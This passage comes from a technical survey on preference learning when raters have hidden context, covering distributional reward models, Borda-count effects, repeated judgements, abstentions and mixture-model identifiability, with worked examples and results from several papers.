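Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to at least detect the hidden context. Their method, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. One version uses a bell curve with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(a)$, and predicts the win rate

$$p(a,b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

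where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other, categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced utility values. Both can report the share of the variation in utility that the text of the answers explains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}.$$

A low $r^2$ suggests that hidden context matters.

The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The criterion is the hidden context. In the original data, a model can infer it from the prompt, because the harmlessness raters mostly saw prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human rater, its labels matched the rater's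 63% of the time.

For the version with bell curves, $r^2$ was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the criteria lowered $r^2$ in both versions, as it should. But the categorical version's $r^2$ on harmlessness alone was the same as the other version's on the mixture, so a value of $r^2$ means little without another from the same version to compare it with.

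The researchers then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. They ranked the answers by mean utility, as usual, and also by the 1st percentile of each answer's utility distribution, a risk-averse method that penalises answers that raters disagree about.

| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
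|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curves, by mean | Mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curves, risk-averse | Mixed | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse categorical model preferred the harmful answer in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the ordinary model, and was two points less accurate on helpfulness. The risk-averse bell-curve model preferred the harmful answer in only nine fewer pairs than the ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance. Both versions did worse than the ordinary model when they ranked answers by mean score, so the benefit came from risk aversion. The study tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

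Anonymous data can reveal spread through how win rates vary across opponents. In the table of votes, A wins 60% of the time against both B and C, even though B nearly always beats C. A very wide distribution for A would explain this. Bell curves fitted to those three win rates would also give A the highest mean, so the method would correct Borda count's mistake here.

The learner has no such clue in the painkiller example, which has only two answers. It can fit the 51.7% by putting the mean of A above the mean of B by 0.04 of their combined standard deviation, but that standard deviation could be anything, and B is actually the better answer. Even with many answers, the estimated spread depends on assumptions that the learner cannot fully check against the data. The formula treats the utilities of two answers as independent, although one context affects both. Shirali and colleagues prove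 that no *M-estimator*, a broad class that includes maximum likelihood, can consistently estimate the variance of utility differences from anonymous comparisons without further assumptions. A wide distribution also does not show what the hidden context is, which raters had it, or whether they simply made mistakes. The learner would need a mixture model, and usually richer data, to estimate a few distinct kinds of rater.

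### Whether to accept Borda count

Since the learner cannot recover the average utility, it might use the ranking that Bradley–Terry gives, which follows Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the context shifts the utility of each answer independently, with the same well-behaved distribution of shifts for every answer. Ordinary carelessness might meet this condition, but a warning that matters only to some readers does not, because the reader's need for it changes the utility of only the answers that include it.

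Borda count also has merits as a voting rule. It limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous. Its worst-case loss is bounded, at least when there is no requirement to stay close to an original model. Among rules that award points for each place in a voter's ranking, it is the only one that a learner can compute from win rates alone. Copeland's rule, which instead counts how many rivals an answer beats by majority, also needs only win rates and would put A first in the table of votes.

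A serious objection is that the result depends on which answers the developer includes. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater. The first type values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the second values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, and Borda count puts it first if the third answer makes up 2% of the answers that raters see. At 4%, the first answer wins. The winner changes in this way even with unlimited comparisons.

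They also looked for this effect in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, after estimating each political group's rewards from the options its members chose. Changing the mix of options in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the mix was enough to change the ranking. The surveys are an odd test, however. One question asked people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase, which concerns the respondent's own plans rather than an outcome for everyone.

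Borda count can also favour an answer that few people like much. For example, a third of raters might love long summaries, a third might love short ones, and the rest might slightly prefer medium ones. In Shirali and colleagues' version of this example, medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, for example by always voting against the main rival of their favourite. If the method averaged raters' own scores instead, they would be tempted to exaggerate.

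The arguments from fairness apply best when raters want different things. If raters share an objective and differ only in context, there is less reason to limit the influence of strong preferences. The raters who thought of blood thinners noticed a danger that the other 70% would also want the chatbot to mention. A rule that gives each context an equal vote discards information about how serious that danger is.

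## Repeated judgements from the same expert

With anonymous comparisons of the two painkiller answers, a learner cannot distinguish a population in which 70% of contexts favour A by 1 and 30% favour B by 4 from one in which everyone favours A by 0.07. It can if each rater judges the pair twice. In the mixed population, the chance that a rater picks A both times is

$$0.7 \times 0.731^2 + 0.3 \times 0.018^2 = 0.374.$$

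In the uniform population it is only $0.517^2 = 0.267$.

The two figures differ because, in the mixed population, the first choice is evidence about the context. A rater who picked A once is 99% likely to have pictured a reader who takes no blood thinners, and will pick A again with probability 0.72. In the uniform population, the probability of picking A the second time is 0.517, whatever the rater chose first.

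To put this in general terms, let $p(c)$ be the probability that an expert with context $c$ picks A, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be 1 if the expert picks A on the first and second occasion, and 0 otherwise. Assume that the context stays the same and that the two answers are independent given the context. Then $\mathbb{E}[Y_1 Y_2 \mid c] = p(c)^2$, and averaging over contexts gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = \mathbb{E}[p(c)^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}[p(c)]\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}\big(p(c)\big).$$

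The covariance of two answers from one expert equals the variance between experts. Slips and indecision make each answer less predictable, but they are independent from one occasion to the next, so they add nothing to the covariance. The identity holds for any choice rule, including Bradley–Terry. For the painkiller answers, the variance is 0.374 − 0.267 = 0.107. About 20 raters answering twice are enough for this difference to equal two standard errors.

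### What a split vote can mean

Raters may split evenly because they have different contexts, because each of them wavers, or because nobody prefers either option but they have to choose one on the form. Saravanan and colleagues work out which of these explanations each kind of data can rule out.

In their model, a rater with context $c$ has no preference with probability $a(c)$ and then tosses a fair coin if forced to choose. They score a choice of A as $+1$ and a choice of B as $-1$, and write $m(c)$ for the rater's average score. Three numbers describe the population:

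- $\mu = \mathbb{E}[m(c)]$, the overall leaning towards A,
- $\tau = \mathrm{Var}(m(c))$, the lasting disagreement between raters,
- $\alpha = \mathbb{E}[a(c)]$, the share of answers with no preference behind them.

Anonymous forced choices reveal only $\mu$, because the share of votes for A is $(1+\mu)/2$ whatever the other two numbers are. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the explanations compatible with a given $\mu$ are exactly those with

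$$\alpha + |\mu| \le 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha + \tau + \mu^2 \le 1,$$

where neither $\alpha$ nor $\tau$ can be negative. These limits hold because a rater who has no preference with probability $a$ can lean either way by at most $1-a$, so $m^2 \le |m| \le 1-a$. Averaging $|m|$ over raters gives the first limit. Averaging $m^2$ gives the second, because $\mathbb{E}[m^2] = \tau + \mu^2$. To see that nothing inside the limits can be excluded, start with a population of identical raters, which has $\tau = 0$. A population in which some raters always prefer A, some always prefer B and the rest never have a preference reaches the largest possible $\tau$. Mixing these two populations gives every value in between.

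For the painkiller answers, $\mu$ is 0.034, so the anonymous data are consistent with any $\tau$ from 0 to 0.999. The true value of $\tau$ is 0.427, which is four times the earlier variance because the scores now run from $-1$ to $+1$.

Repeated judgements identify $\tau$ through the covariance, but two disagreement rates are also enough. Two different raters disagree about the painkiller answers 49.9% of the time, while one rater asked twice changes their judgement 28.6% of the time. The difference between two such rates is always $\tau/2$.

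Repeats don't identify $\alpha$, since a rater who has no preference and tosses a new coin each time looks exactly like one who wavers. Identifying $\alpha$ requires an option to abstain. If raters abstain exactly when they would otherwise have tossed a coin, the abstention rate is $\alpha$, and the votes for A minus the votes for B, as a share of all answers, give $\mu$. Abstentions don't identify $\tau$, however, so estimating all three numbers requires both repeats and an option to abstain. A single "can't say" button still merges ties with pairs that the rater finds impossible to compare, and distinguishing these requires separate buttons.

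If raters can't abstain and undecided raters don't split evenly, the majority can choose the option that fewer raters prefer. Suppose that 60% of raters choose A. Of all raters, 20% might prefer A, 40% might prefer B, and the other 40% might have no preference and click on A because it comes first. Saravanan and colleagues show that if the learner doesn't know how undecided raters choose, anonymous votes no longer identify $\mu$.

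They also ran simulations with 360 questions. A third of the questions had mostly noisy answers, a third had lasting disagreement ($\tau = 0.35$), and a third had many raters without a preference ($\alpha = 0.35$). The leanings $\mu$ were the same in each third. For each question, a learner had to decide whether to average out the noise, personalise, or ask for more information. With 512 anonymous votes per question, it could do no better than chance. Repeated judgements let it identify the questions with lasting disagreement, and abstentions let it identify those with undecided raters. It needed both to sort all three kinds reliably. The simulated raters followed the same model as the proofs, so the simulations check the mathematics and do not show how real raters behave.

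### How many repeats a ranking needs

Knowing the variance between raters is not enough to determine which answer is better. Suppose that half of all raters pick A with probability 0.844 and the other half with probability 0.190. If each rater answers twice, both choices are A 37.4% of the time and a single choice is A 51.7% of the time, just as in the painkiller population. Yet A is better here by 0.12 on average, while B is better by 0.5 in the painkiller population. This is why the pairs of judgements that Shirali and colleagues use allow only an approximate correction. A third answer from each rater would separate these two populations, since the probability of choosing A three times is 0.304 here and 0.274 in the painkiller population, but other pairs of populations would still give the same results.

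In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao work out how many repeats are enough to rank options by average utility when any two differ by at least $\Delta$. In each context, meaning one user with one task, the learner gets $d$ independent judgements of the same pair. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a rater's log-odds of preferring one option to another are $\beta$ times the difference in utility, where the learner knows $\beta$.

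The obvious method is to estimate the utility difference in each context by maximum likelihood, restrict it to the possible range, −1 to 1, and average over contexts. This estimate is biased, and more so for strong preferences than for moderate ones. If the true difference is 1, the restriction corrects overestimates but not underestimates, so the estimate is too low on average by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. If the true difference is ½, the restriction rarely matters, and the bias is only of order $1/d$.

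For example, let $\beta = 1$, and suppose that 34% of raters favour A by 1 while 66% favour B by 0.5. A is better on average by 0.01. With four judgements per rater, the estimate converges to −0.019, so the method ranks B first however many raters take part. Each rater would have to make roughly 1,000 judgements to bring the bias below 0.01. In general, this method needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ judgements per rater.

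A better method drops the restriction. If A wins $W$ of the $d$ judgements, the unrestricted estimate of the log-odds is $\log W - \log(d-W)$, which is infinite when one option wins every time. Aiyer and Shao replace the logarithms with *harmonic numbers*, $H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$ with $H_0 = 0$, and use

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big(H_W - H_{d-W}\big).$$

With $\beta = 1$, a rater who picks A five times out of five counts as 2.28, and one who picks it four times out of five counts as 1.08. The reason for choosing these numbers is that the log-odds equal an infinite series,

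$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k},$$

and the expected value of $H_W - H_{d-W}$ is exactly the sum of its first $d$ terms. The missing terms shrink exponentially as $d$ grows, so the number of repeats only has to grow like $\log(1/\Delta)$. In the example with 34% and 66%, six judgements per rater are enough to put A first.

However, the constant multiplying the logarithm grows quickly with $\beta$. Each extra judgement multiplies the bound on the remaining error by roughly $\Lambda(\beta)$, which is 0.73 for $\beta = 1$ but 0.98 for $\beta = 4$. The painkiller example corresponds to $\beta = 4$, because its strongest preference is 4 log-odds. In that example, the corrected estimate first favours B with five judgements per rater, by only 0.003 log-odds. The margin grows to 0.13 with ten judgements and 0.48 with a hundred, compared with a true difference of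 0.5.

No method can improve on the logarithm. A particular sequence of $d$ judgements with $w$ wins for A has probability $p^w(1-p)^{d-w}$, which is a polynomial in $p$ of degree $d$. Two populations in which $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$ have the same averages therefore produce the same distribution of data, however many raters take part. But the log-odds are not a polynomial in $p$, so their average can differ between the two populations, even in sign. Aiyer and Shao show that this can hide an average utility gap at least of order $\tanh(\beta/4)^d/d$. For $\beta = 4$, their bound gives 0.074 with two judgements per rater and 0.002 with ten.

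Most contexts need far fewer judgements than this maximum. In the series above, $p^k$ is the chance that A wins all of the first $k$ judgements, so the learner can estimate each term by checking whether that happened. The learner draws a random stopping point for each context and gives later terms more weight to compensate for the contexts where it stopped earlier. This technique, called *Russian roulette*, needs a constant number of judgements per context on average, although the largest number still grows like $\log(1/\Delta)$. In simulations with gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, the average was between 1 and 2.24.

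For a more realistic test, the researchers took votes from Chatbot Arena, sorted the prompts into 30 clusters and estimated how five language models compared in each cluster. They then set the models' average utilities 0.005 apart and simulated repeated votes. When they reweighted the clusters to mislead the obvious method, without changing any average, that method needed many more repeats. The reweighting hardly affected the harmonic correction, Russian roulette or a third method, which corrects the restricted estimates with a lookup table. The real votes supplied only the differences between clusters, so the experiment does not show whether the leaderboard ranks these models correctly.

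Public datasets rarely contain many judgements that can be traced to the same expert. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and a user's votes need not concern the same prompt. According to *MixDPO* (2026), about 115 annotators produced Anthropic's HH dataset, so many of them must have judged a large number of pairs, but the public release does not show who judged which pairs.

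### Contexts that persist across different questions

When an expert's context stays the same, it also links their answers to different questions. Distributional preference learning ignores this link because it gives each option its own distribution of utilities. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue that ignoring the link does little harm when a chatbot gives a single answer, but can be a serious problem when an agent passes through several states.

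Suppose half the experts value states A and B at 1 and state C at 0, while the other half value A and B at 0 and C at 1. For each state, half the experts assign 1 and half assign 0. If we consider each state's distribution separately, a path through A and B is as good as a path through B and C. But the first path gives one group 2 and the other group 0, while the second gives everyone 1.

Their method, *Pareto-optimal preference learning* (POPL), therefore looks for a set of complete reward functions or policies, so that each can represent one group's view of every state. It works as follows:

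1. Generate a pool of random candidates.
2. Put all the judgements in random order and go through them, dropping every candidate that ranks a pair the wrong way round. If this would drop all the remaining candidates, skip the judgement.
3. Copy a surviving candidate into a new pool, and repeat step 2 with new random orders until the pool is full.
4. Change the candidates slightly at random and start again from step 2.

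When two judgements conflict, the one earlier in the order takes priority. An order that happens to begin with one group's judgements therefore tends to select a candidate that suits that group. The survivors are *Pareto-optimal* within the pool, meaning that no other candidate gets all the same judgements right plus others.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that if judgements contain no errors, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal among all possible policies. However, a Pareto-optimal policy need not be the best for any group. Suppose some raters prefer thorough answers and others prefer concise ones. A reward function that matches the first group on one question and the second group on another can also be Pareto-optimal, even if no rater holds that combination of views. POPL trains without group labels, so the training data cannot exclude such a function. After training, the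 learner uses a small batch of judgements from one group to choose a candidate for that group. In the first experiment, this batch was 2% of the size of the training set.

In that experiment, POPL found a suitable reward function for each of the two simulated groups, while a Bayesian method found one for only one group. In a grid world where the groups preferred different doors on the way to a goal, POPL learned a policy for each door. A comparison method that trained many policies on the pooled judgements learned to use only one door. On simulated robot tasks, where one group wanted slow, safe movements and the other wanted speed, POPL's best policies tended to suit both groups better than the alternatives.

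The researchers also used the 187 jailbreak pairs that Siththaranjan and colleagues had used to test distributional preference learning. POPL preferred the harmful answer in 17.6% of pairs when it ranked answers by their average reward across candidates, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Ranking by the 10th percentile lowered this to 15.0%, slightly worse than the 13.4% of the best distributional model. Accuracy on helpfulness was about two points below the ordinary model's in all these cases. These results are encouraging for safety but provide little evidence about lasting contexts, because each test involved a single answer.

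### Memory and changing contexts

The covariance identity assumes that an expert's answers are independent given the context. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes the variance between experts look larger than it is. If raters in the uniform population copied their earlier answer 43% of the time, they would pick A twice with probability 0.374, the same as raters in the mixed population. Their answers would then look like evidence of hidden contexts even though there were none.

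Changes of context have the opposite effect. If half the raters in the mixed population had drawn a new context by the second session, the covariance would fall from 0.107 to 0.053. A longer gap gives raters more time to forget their answers, but also more time for their contexts to change. Both lower the agreement between sessions, so a fall in agreement does not show which happened.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better, but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

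Ignoring ties, we would expect 68% agreement if everyone kept the same context, forgot their first answer and chose their favourite 80% of the time. We would also expect 68% if people always gave the same answer within a context, contexts favoured the two answers equally often, and 64% of the comparisons had a newly drawn context by the second session. The learner would need other evidence to choose between these explanations.

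Raters also differ in how consistent they are. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much annotators' ratings varied within a theme in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about harm. Most annotators were more consistent than random answers would be, but consistency varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad annotators to remove. Aiyer and Shao's methods assume one known $\beta$ for everybody, so they cannot distinguish a careless rater with a strong preference from a careful rater with a weak one. The covariance identity does not need a common $\beta$, but without one, the variance it gives also includes differences in how careful raters are. If half the raters pick A 90% of the time and the other half answer at random, the variance is 0.04 even if nobody prefers B.

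Asking each expert different questions that the same context affects can reduce the effect of memory. An expert who remembers all their painkiller answers still has to think about a new pair on cough medicine. If the choice probabilities on two such questions are $p_1(c)$ and $p_2(c)$, the covariance of the answers is $\mathrm{Cov}(p_1(c), p_2(c))$. But this covariance differs from the variance on either question, and could be zero even if experts have lasting disagreements about both. To use it, the learner needs a model of how one context affects several questions.

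## Recovering a small number of context types

The simplest model of how one context affects several questions has only a few possible contexts. Suppose that every rater has one of $k$ context types, and that type $t$ makes up a share $w_t$ of the raters. A rater of type $t$ chooses the long answer to question $j$ with probability $p_{tj}$, independently of that rater's other answers. If $y_j$ is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, the probability that a random rater gives the answers $y_1, \dots, y_J$ is

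$$P(y_1,\dots,y_J) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} w_t \prod_{j=1}^{J} p_{tj}^{\,y_j}\,(1-p_{tj})^{1-y_j}.$$

This is a *finite mixture*. The $p_{tj}$ can be any probabilities, so the types do not yet have to share an objective or follow the softmax rule.

The order of the types doesn't affect the sum, so all $k!$ ways of labelling them fit equally well. A learner may find that a fifth of the raters usually choose long answers, but someone has to read the questions to identify these raters as the thorough-minded ones. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) note in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* that relabelling does little harm to maximum likelihood but can cause major problems for Bayesian learners. A posterior that covers every labelling equally gives all the types the same average, so the learner first has to fix the labels, for example by ordering the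 types by size.

### Two sets of answers

Suppose that 20% of raters are thorough-minded and choose the long answer with probability 0.9 on question 1 and 0.8 on question 2. The other 80% are concise-minded and choose it with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3. Then 24% of raters choose the long answer twice, 26% only on question 1, 16% only on question 2, and 34% never. All the mixtures in this table produce exactly these figures:

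| Share of first type | First type, questions 1 and 2 | Second type, questions 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (true) | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 and 0.9 | 0.42 and 0.275 |

Infinitely many other pairs of types fit the same data. Let $w$ be the share of the first type and $d_j$ the difference between the two types' probabilities on question $j$. The data give the average rate for each question and the covariance of the two answers, which is $w(1-w)d_1d_2 = 0.04$. Any $w$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ that satisfy this equation will fit, as long as all the probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

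Replacing each question by a set of ten does not help if the learner still treats the data as two sets. Let $A$ be a matrix with one row per type, which gives the probability of every answer pattern in the first set, multiplied by the type's share. Let $B$ give the probabilities for the second set. The table of joint probabilities is $A^\top B$, but for any invertible matrix $S$,

$$A^\top B = (A^\top S)(S^{-1}B).$$

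If none of the probabilities is zero, many choices of $S$ close to the identity matrix turn one valid mixture into another.

### Three sets of answers

On a third question, thorough-minded raters choose the long answer with probability 0.7 and concise-minded raters with probability 0.2. The even split in the table's second row can still match the results for every pair of questions if its types choose the long answer to the third question with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. But under that split, 10.8% of raters would choose the long answer all three times, and the true figure is 12%.

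To recover the types directly, let $m_j$ be the average rate on question $j$ and $C_{ij}$ the covariance of the answers to questions $i$ and $j$. The new information is

$$E = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y_1-m_1)(Y_2-m_2)(Y_3-m_3)\big] = w(1-w)(1-2w)\,d_1d_2d_3,$$

which is 0.012 here. Dividing its square by the product of the three covariances removes the differences $d_j$:

$$\frac{E^2}{C_{12}C_{13}C_{23}} = \frac{(1-2w)^2}{w(1-w)} = \frac{0.012^2}{0.04^3} = 2.25.$$

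The solutions are $w = 0.2$ and $w = 0.8$, which are the same mixture with the labels swapped. Then $d_1^2 = C_{12}C_{13}/\big(C_{23}\,w(1-w)\big) = 0.25$, so the types differ by 0.5 on question 1. Since the average rate is 0.5, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4. The same calculation gives the probabilities for the other questions.

The learner needs about 330 raters for $E$ to be two standard errors from zero. If the types differed half as much on every question, $E$ would be an eighth as large, and the learner would need over 20,000 raters.

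Joseph Kruskal proved the general result in the 1970s, and Allman and colleagues applied it to mixtures. Divide each expert's answers into three sets that are independent given the type. For set $j$, let $M_j$ be the matrix whose rows give each type's probabilities for all the possible answer patterns. The *Kruskal rank* $I_j$ is the largest number such that *every* choice of $I_j$ rows is linearly independent. If every type has a positive share and

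$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2k+2,$$

then the data determine all the shares and probabilities up to relabelling.

With two types, the sum must be 6, so the types have to differ in all three sets. If they behaved the same way on question 3, the ranks would be 2, 2 and 1, and that question wouldn't help the learner. The Kruskal rank can be lower than the ordinary rank. For example, if two of three types behave the same way in a set, the ordinary rank may still be 2, but the Kruskal rank is 1 because those two rows are the same.

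More types require more questions, which the learner can combine into larger sets. Allman and colleagues prove that $2\lceil \log_2 k \rceil + 1$ questions with two possible answers generically suffice for $k$ types. This means three questions for two types, five for three or four, and seven for five to eight. Four questions are too few for three types. Goodman found that infinitely many mixtures still fit the data in this case, even though the data supply 15 free numbers and there are only 14 unknowns.

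The theorem also assumes that the learner knows $k$. In practice, researchers usually try several values.

### Rankings

An anonymous ranking can do some of the work of grouped data, because all the comparisons within it share one context. The usual model is *Plackett–Luce*, which extends the softmax rule: the expert picks the best option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. For three options,

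$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ 3) = \frac{e^{u_1}}{e^{u_1}+e^{u_2}+e^{u_3}} \cdot \frac{e^{u_2}}{e^{u_2}+e^{u_3}}.$$

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that mixtures of $k$ Plackett-Luce models over $m$ options are not identifiable when $m \le 2k-1$. For example, suppose there are two types of rater and three options, A, B and C, and every rater finds B and C equally good. In one population, 70% of raters put A first with probability 0.4 and the other 30% do so with probability 0.8. In another, 20% put A first with probability 0.2 and the other 80% do so with probability 0.6. In both populations, A comes first 52% of the time, second 29% and third 19%, and each of the six possible rankings is as common in one population as in the other.

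The general proof works the same way. If all the options but one are equally good, only the position of the remaining option is informative, and that position can take only $m$ values. These are too few to distinguish $2k$ different Plackett–Luce models, so some mixture of $k$ of them matches a mixture of the other $k$.

This means some mixtures cannot be identified, but most may still be recoverable. With two types, four options are enough to identify every mixture. With $m \ge 6$ options, Zhao and colleagues prove generic identifiability for up to $\lfloor (m-2)/2 \rfloor!$ types, which is two types with six options, six with eight and 24 with ten. They point out that an earlier analysis of an Irish election, which found four voting blocs among rankings of five candidates, meets neither condition. A different set of blocs might fit those votes equally well, though nobody has shown that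 one does.

When there are two types, anonymous pairwise comparisons can be enough to recover both. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the win rates among five or more options generically determine both types' Bradley–Terry values and their shares. Four options are too few because they give six win rates for seven unknowns, whereas five give ten for nine. The proof treats the win rates as a system of polynomial equations. Under a technical condition, almost all cases of such a system have the same number of solutions, so checking one case by computer was enough.

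This theorem is compatible with the earlier result that no method can be guaranteed to rank answers by average utility from anonymous comparisons. The earlier proof covers every possible population and limits the number of comparisons, whereas this theorem allows exceptions, assumes exactly two types and requires unlimited data.

Experiments with more types have given mixed results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, trained a small language model on artificial rankings in which every answer had a separate score for each type. They measured how often the model assigned new rankings to the right type. With three or four types, it did no better than guessing when each ranking compared only two answers, but it could recover the types from longer rankings.

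Part of this failure would remain even if the model had learned the types perfectly, because a single comparison gives little evidence about which type of expert made it. But if three equally common types had unrelated rankings and never made mistakes, someone who knew those rankings could assign 58% of single comparisons correctly, compared with 33% by guessing. So the model probably also failed to learn the types.

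The number of options matters as well as the length of each ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted mixtures of Bradley–Terry models to pairwise choices made by language models. On artificial data, the method recovered up to four types well but did worse with five. Each of their real tasks had 50 options, which gives 1,225 pairwise win rates from which to estimate about 200 unknowns when there are four types.

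Li and colleagues lengthen short rankings by generating extra answers and placing them below all the answers that annotators ranked. This improved performance by 4.6% over the original rankings. The annotators never saw the extra answers, so the low placement is an assumption. It is plausible on average, since over 81% of the generated answers scored below the existing ones, but it adds no evidence about how the types differ.

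### Choosing from three options

A learner could ask each rater for the best of three answers instead of a full ranking. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) compares this with asking for the better of two. In the paper's model, an answer has known features $\psi$, such as relevance and style, and a rater with weights $b$ values it at $b^\top\psi$. The learner wants to recover the distribution of $b$ across raters. The paper establishes three results.

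With one pair per rater, the distribution of weights is not identifiable. If half the raters have weights $b$ and half have $-b$, every win rate is 50% whatever $b$ is, because $\Lambda(x) + \Lambda(-x) = 1$.

**One choice from three or more answers per rater.** The distribution is identifiable under conditions that they take from a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues:

- the features of every answer can vary freely within some range around zero,
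- the raters' weights are independent of which answers they see, and
- very large weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments to determine it, as they do for normal and uniform distributions.

If a rater compares many pairs and the pairs are varied enough, the rater's choice probabilities determine the rater's weights. This requires at least as many different pairs as features, and enough answers to estimate the probabilities.

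To see why a third option helps, suppose half the raters value three answers at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half value them at −2, 0 and 2. Each answer wins half its pairwise comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when raters choose from all three, only 12% pick the second answer, compared with a third if everyone were indifferent.

The paper calls pairs "fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse user preferences", which is a broader claim than its proof supports. Raters with opposite weights can't be detected from pairs because they cancel out. For example, a population with 60% of raters at $b$ and 40% at $-b$ gives the same win rates as one with 20% at $b$ and 80% indifferent. Two types that are not opposites can usually be detected from the win rates, as the theorem about five options shows.

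EM-DPO uses expectation-maximisation to train one language model per type. A second algorithm combines these models into one designed to minimise the largest loss for any type.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each rater chose once among phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The table shows, for each personality, how often the best trained model preferred the right phrase.

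| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Three-way choices helped with the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap between hidden and known types remained. A choice from three also carries more information than a choice from two, so identifiability may not explain the whole improvement.

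In a second experiment, simulated raters from four countries each answered 32 opinion-poll questions, choosing between two options each time. EM-DPO was more accurate than a single model for Britain and Pakistan but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. Its average accuracy was only half a point higher. The combined model did better on fairness, with a largest loss of 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single model trained on everyone.

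### Demonstrations

In demonstrations, an expert's choices at different times can take the place of answers to different questions. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, give conditions for recovering each type's choice probabilities. In a simple case, where the state changes in the same way for every type, three periods per expert are enough if

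- the recorded circumstances can take at least as many values as there are types, and
- changes in these circumstances affect the types' choices in sufficiently different ways.

Recorded circumstances help most when there are more than two types. With three types of intensive-care doctor, for instance, three decisions to admit or refuse a patient, one in each period, give only seven independent numbers from which to determine 11 unknowns. But three periods are enough if the records distinguish three levels of severity and the types respond to severity differently enough. With only two types, three periods can be enough even at a single level of severity, as in the example with three questions, if one type admits more patients than the other in every period.

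Three periods are not enough in general if a choice also depends on what the expert did before, because the periods are no longer independent given the type. Kasahara and Shimotsu show that six periods can suffice if the expert's behaviour depends only on the previous period and follows the same rule throughout.

These results give the learner each type's policy but not the reward behind it. If the learner could separate the two nurses' pooled records in this way, it would find one nurse who moves half the time and another who moves from East 12% of the time and from West 88%. Their planning horizons would still be unknown, so the ambiguity between horizons and rewards would remain.

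### Types whose behaviour is partly known

The learner may know that some types never make certain choices. For example, vegans do not buy meat, and a doctor with no free beds cannot admit anyone. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) ask when such knowledge lets the learner recover the types' shares from a single set of overall choice rates. Let $p$ be the vector of overall rates, $\pi$ the vector of the types' shares, and $M$ the matrix of probabilities that each type chooses each option. Then $p = M\pi$.

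They prove that the shares are generically identifiable if and only if we can match every type to a different option that it might choose. If there is only one such matching, the shares are identifiable without exception. In their example, the first type always chooses $x$, the second chooses $x$ or $z$, and the third may choose $x$, $y$ or $z$. The only matching pairs the first type with $x$, the second with $z$ and the third with $y$.

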